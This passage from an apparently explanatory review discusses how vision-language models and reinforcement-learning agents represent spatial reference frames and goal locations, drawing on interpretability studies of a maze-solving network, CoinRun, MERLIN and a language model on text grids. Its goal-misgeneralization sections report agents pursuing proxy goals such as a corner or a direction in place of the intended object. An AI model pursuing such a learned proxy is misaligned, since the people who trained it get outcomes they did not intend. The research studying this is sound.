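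The maps help explain the failures with images. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tracked their own heading with 93% and 99% accuracy, but their final maps gave the right facing direction for only 20% and 32% of objects. Guessing among four directions would give 25%. In the text version, which states the directions, both models exceeded 90%.

To describe a scene from an object's viewpoint, a model needs the object's facing direction, which serves as the heading in the conversion formula. On questions of this kind, both models scored 37% with images and at least 70% with text. When Zhang and colleagues gave them the correct map, their accuracy across all tasks rose to about 95%. The models can therefore convert a written map into a view fairly well, and their main difficulty is building the map from their observations.

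The written map, which Zhang and colleagues call a probe of the model's internal belief, is not a probe of its activations. The prompt specifies the reference frame, and a model that held its observations in egocentric form could convert them when asked. Later maps also often misplaced objects that earlier ones had placed correctly, which could happen if the model worked out each map afresh from its history.

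GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, so newer models may score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's perfect route scores show that this kind of weakness can disappear quickly, at least in text.

### Evidence from inside vision models

A model that answers from the camera's viewpoint when another is required might represent only the camera's frame, or it might represent both frames and use the wrong one.

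Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, examined the internal activity of an older model, LLaVA-1.5-13B. On their main test of a pictured figure's viewpoint, the model was always right when the figure faced roughly the same way as the camera and always wrong when it faced roughly the opposite way. Yet the activity of some of the model's units varied smoothly with the figure's angle.

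Leonard and Murray see these units as precursors of allocentric reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the units respond to faces, so their activity varies with the figure's angle because its face is visible from the front but not from behind. The units do show that information about the figure's orientation reaches the language part of the model, but not that the model uses it to work out what is on the figure's left.

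The model could use the information after fine-tuning with special tokens for the figure's orientation and the positions of its shoulders and hips. Its accuracy on the opposite-facing figures rose from 0% to 100%. When the training expressed the same information in ordinary words, accuracy rose to 85%.

The visual input may be a weak point in other models too. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) tests image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into activations, with their weights held fixed. The task was to choose whether an object should move forward and then turn, or turn first. An object facing east that moves and then turns left ends up one step east, but if it turns first it ends up one step north, so the better order depends on its heading. Linear decoders recovered position well, with an R² of 0.87 to 0.97, but heading was the limiting variable. Across 48 layers,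 the better a linear probe could read the heading, the lower the rate of wrong choices, with a rank correlation of −0.98. The paper notes that the mathematics of the task makes such a correlation likely, so the main finding is that the encoders do not represent heading well.

For a more direct test, researchers could train a probe for left and right on pictures of figures facing away from the camera, then test it on figures facing the camera, whose left is the camera's right. They could then edit the model's representation of the figure's orientation and check whether its answer switches between left and right. No study of a current vision-language model seems to have reported either experiment.

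## How agents represent the location of a goal

Training may not determine which goal a navigating agent learns. Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that is always in the top right corner of a maze. It could learn to seek an object (the cheese), a place (the corner), a direction (up and to the right) or a displacement (a fixed number of squares right and up from its starting point). The mouse would earn the same reward with any of these goals until the maze changed. If the cheese is then moved and the mouse still heads for the corner, it is pursuing a proxy goal, a target that coincided with reward in training.

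### One maze, four goals

The example is a 9 × 9 maze with no inner walls, with columns counted from the left and rows from the bottom. In training, the mouse starts in the centre at (5, 5) and the cheese is at (9, 9). The table shows where each goal would lead the mouse after a single change.

| Change | Object: cheese | Place: corner | Direction: up and right | Displacement: 4 right, 4 up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
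| None | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |
| Move the cheese to (9, 1) | (9, 1) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |
| Move the start to (1, 1) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (5, 5) |
| Remove the outer walls | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | past (9, 9) | (9, 9) |
| Turn the whole maze 90 degrees clockwise | (9, 1) | (9, 1) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |

Together, these changes separate every pair of goals. Place and direction are the hardest to tell apart, because movement up and to the right has to stop at the top-right corner. The last row assumes that the direction and displacement follow the picture's axes, and that a mark on the walls identifies the corner after the turn. Shifting the whole maze across a larger picture would also distinguish a place in the maze from a place in the picture.

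When an agent always sees a whole maze from above in the same orientation, the screen and world frames coincide. "The top right of the screen" and "the north-east corner" are the same place unless the picture is turned or shifted. If the agent moves up, down, left and right, it also has no heading, so a position relative to the agent is an offset such as "3 right and 4 up".

A mouse seeking cheese in a maze could store the cheese's location as fixed maze coordinates, such as (9, 9), or as an offset from itself, such as 4 right and 4 up, which it would update at every step. Changing the maze can show which target the mouse seeks, but usually not which of these two codes it uses.

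### Coins and cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave early demonstrations of proxy goals. In the paper's version of the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ran to the right-hand end without collecting it.

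The coin influenced the agent slightly: the agent missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one. Training on 100,000 different levels had not prevented the failure, because the coin was at the end of every level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it.

To test whether the agent was seeking a place or following a direction, the team let it pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so the wall was not its destination. It is also unlikely that the agent was aiming for a point at a fixed distance from the start, because its network had no memory and could not track how far it had come. The remaining explanation is that it was following a direction, although that direction could be "away from the start" rather than "right". A mirrored level, with the start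 at the right-hand end, would distinguish the two.

The network had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimate was highest near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall and fell as the agent moved on. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to a particular place, even though the output that chose the agent's moves had learned to head in a particular direction.

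In the maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the team moved it, the mouse still went to the corner, so the cheese was not its main goal. A rule such as "always go up or right" is also unlikely, because a route through a maze often includes moves down or left. That leaves two possible goals, the corner itself or the point furthest up and to the right that the mouse can reach, which are the same place in a closed maze.

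Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in the top right region, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares. Wider regions made the agents better at finding cheese elsewhere, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that the networks trained with regions 1 or 2 squares wide did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. The network trained with a 5 × 5 region reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the route to it diverged from the route to the corner.

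When an agent learns to seek an object rather than a place, its training may not determine which of the object's features it follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line at random locations, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

An agent might also have no goal and merely repeat a memorised route. To distinguish this from pursuing a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compared how well two kinds of model explained scripted paths through a 20 × 20 grid. Goal-seeking models head for some square on the grid, while the others react only to the type of square in front of them. The method gave goal-seeking a probability of 0.9999 for paths that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a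 memorised route.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues studied the network trained with the 5 × 5 region. The network takes a 64 × 64 pixel image as input and has no memory. About halfway through, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. By inspecting these grids, the team found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was.

The team tested whether the network uses the 11 channels by replacing their activations with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's preferred move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, but they must also carry other information.

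The team could also steer the mouse toward a target by setting one number in one channel to a large positive value, as if cheese were there. This often worked, but less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner. They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct path to a target. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Control was only partial, since at 0.695 per move the mouse would complete a ten-move path without an error about 3% of the time. Placing real cheese at the target worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

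The 11 channels hold a map fixed to the picture. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier blog post on the network, points out that a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so when the cheese moves left in the picture, its trace in the channel moves left too. Each number in a channel's 16 × 16 grid corresponds to a block of 4 × 4 pixels. The reference frame therefore came from the overhead picture and the architecture. If the programmers had centred the picture on the mouse, the same kind of layer would have produced a map centred on the mouse.

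The edits confirm that the frame does not move with the mouse. The edited number stayed in the same position in the grid while the mouse moved. If the map had been centred on the mouse, the false cheese would have moved too, and the mouse could never have reached it.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. With the mouse at its start, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, then calculated the difference. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activations wherever the mouse was, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. If the network stored the cheese's position relative to the mouse, a difference measured at the start should not work elsewhere. The subtraction also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

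The mouse sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese, so a map of where the cheese is doesn't establish that the cheese is the goal. Mini and colleagues predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. Without the distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy fell to 75.9%. The mouse was more likely to pursue cheese that was close to the corner. Its choice therefore depends on both targets, and describing its goal as only an object or only a place is incomplete.

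Nearer the output, the network represents which way to go. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* identifies channels in the last convolutional layer for moves such as "up" and "right", with high values only around the mouse. The project's author tested the "up" channel on two mazes that differed by one wall, each rotated to all four orientations. The channel's total activity was about 35 in the two pictures where the route to the cheese led up, and at most 10.4 in the other six. Its preferred direction is therefore fixed relative to the screen rather than the maze.

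These channels also show how the proxy goal affects the mouse's moves. At forks where the "right" channel was strongly active and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, although the cheese lay that way in only 33%. In the other 67%, the corner lay to the right instead. Disabling the "up" channel raised the success rate from 40% to 52% in mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner. However, any edit that discourages upward moves might help there, whatever the channel represents.

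More recent work on game-playing networks examines whole plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses planning in a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### Goals out of sight

The maze mouse can always see its target. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepMind's MERLIN, an agent that moves through simulated rooms with a first-person view and has to remember where it found the goal. Each time MERLIN reaches the goal, the simulation moves it to a random place and it has to find its way back, so it can't rely on a fixed displacement from its starting point.

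Researchers trained two decoders to locate the goal from MERLIN's memory and internal state. The egocentric decoder chose one of 16 angles and one of 22 distances relative to the agent. The allocentric decoder chose a square in a 15 × 15 grid over the environment. Its average error, summed over the two axes, was 1.67 grid units. If goals were spread evenly over the grid, always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 7.5. Accuracy improved as MERLIN returned to the goal, which suggests that it combined information from several journeys.

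The egocentric decoder was also much more accurate on MERLIN than on the comparison agents. In both frames, decoding from the image-processing layers alone was less accurate, so MERLIN's memory must have contributed. This resembles the finding that some hippocampal neurons in bats signalled the direction of a hidden landing place.

The decoders' success in both frames does not show which frame MERLIN uses, because each decoder had a hidden layer of 256 units and may have converted one frame to the other itself. Testing a linear probe at new headings or editing the stored location would be more informative.

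In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) built an agent that travels through Google Street View images of London, Paris and New York by turning and going forward. It receives its goal in world-fixed terms, as a list of numbers giving the goal's proximity to 644 landmarks. These numbers don't change as the agent moves, so it has to work out which way to turn.

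In this design, a recurrent goal module receives the goal and the image, and a recurrent policy module chooses the moves without receiving the goal directly. The team hoped the goal module would learn to pass on directions relative to the agent. To check, they trained a decoder with one hidden layer to read the goal's egocentric direction from the goal module's 256 units. Its average error was about 60 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guessing.

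This is weak evidence for an egocentric code. The decoder could also recover the goal's position on the city map, but that was already in the input. The team had also trained the goal module to predict the agent's heading, one of the quantities the conversion needs. The decoder read the module's internal units, whereas the policy module receives 64 outputs computed from those units. The egocentric direction may be clearer in those outputs, and decoding it there would have been a better test of the design.

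### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B in a setting closer to the mouse's. The model reads a whole grid as text, with one token per square, and moves up, down, left or right towards a marked goal. Reflecting the grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change the model's performance, so it shows no sign of the mouse's attachment to one corner.

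Objects could still distract the model. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. The team suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games.

To find out where the model represents the goal, researchers trained probes on its activations just before it began to reason. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of one square, and classified the square as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1% of squares correctly and a nonlinear probe 75.7%. The researchers concluded that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

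The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the linear probe adds a score based on the activations to one based on the coordinates. For any given state of the model, it can therefore divide the grid into at most five unbroken regions with straight edges, one per label. No such division matches a grid with scattered walls, even if the model encodes every square linearly. Training a separate linear probe for each square, as researchers did for Othello, would be a fairer test.

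The nonlinear probe found 83% to 99% of goals, depending on grid size, but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. When the team took only the most likely square for the agent and for the goal, each was on average less than two steps from the true location, even on 15 × 15 grids.

They then tested whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded map. The table compares the moves with the best ones on the true grid and on the decoded map. The last column gives the share of the model's mistakes that would have been correct on the decoded map.

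| Grid size | Best move on true grid | Best move on decoded map | Mistakes that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true one, so the decoded map predicts the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid does. The last column, which averages 57.9%, is better evidence that the map reflects something the model relies on. But it needs a baseline, because some mistakes would fit any slightly wrong map. Shifting the agent and goal at random by the same distances would show how many.

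After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while that of a decoder for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The transformer trained on random walks also replaced coordinates with available moves in its last layers. Causal evidence for the map is weaker than in the maze network. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from grids where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, but the model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once. Editing a single layer at the tokens they had probed had no effect.

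The probes tested for positions in fixed rows and columns, so they could not show whether the model also stores the goal's displacement from the agent. The text already supplies a world-fixed grid, and the moves follow the same axes. A first-person version of the task would reveal more about which frame the model tends to use, but the team found that language models, including leading ones, performed poorly when only part of a grid was visible.

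### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Suppose the mouse from the 9 × 9 maze moves to an empty 13 × 13 room with cheese at (4, 10) and starts at (3, 3). If it seeks the cheese, it will go to (4, 10). If it learned a displacement of 4 right and 4 up, it will stop at (7, 7). If it learned a direction, it will go to the far corner at (13, 13). If it learned a place, there are two possibilities, because (9, 9) is no longer the corner. It will stop at (9, 9) if it learned coordinates, but go on to (13, 13) if it learned to find the top right corner. A perfect record in the old maze is not evidence for one of these predictions over another.

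Varying the agent's starting position during training would rule out a fixed displacement, but the cheese would still always be in the corner. Moving the cheese would separate the two, as randomly placing the coins did in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a lack of skill, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

The reference frame matters even when an agent has learned the intended goal, because a world-fixed code depends on knowing the particular place. Mirowski and colleagues trained their city agent without goals in certain square areas, then tested it on goals inside them. It failed to reach 11% of these goals when the areas were about 250 metres wide, 20% at 500 metres and 38% at 1 kilometre. It still covered the first half of the journey in a similar number of steps, so it seems to have known roughly where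 the new goals were.

When the team moved the agent to a new part of New York, they kept the image-processing layers and the policy module unchanged and trained only a new goal module. The agent learned to navigate the new area almost as well as an agent trained only on that area. We would expect this if the goal module stores world-fixed knowledge of one area and outputs directions that mean the same thing in any area, although the 60-degree error makes it uncertain whether those directions are egocentric.
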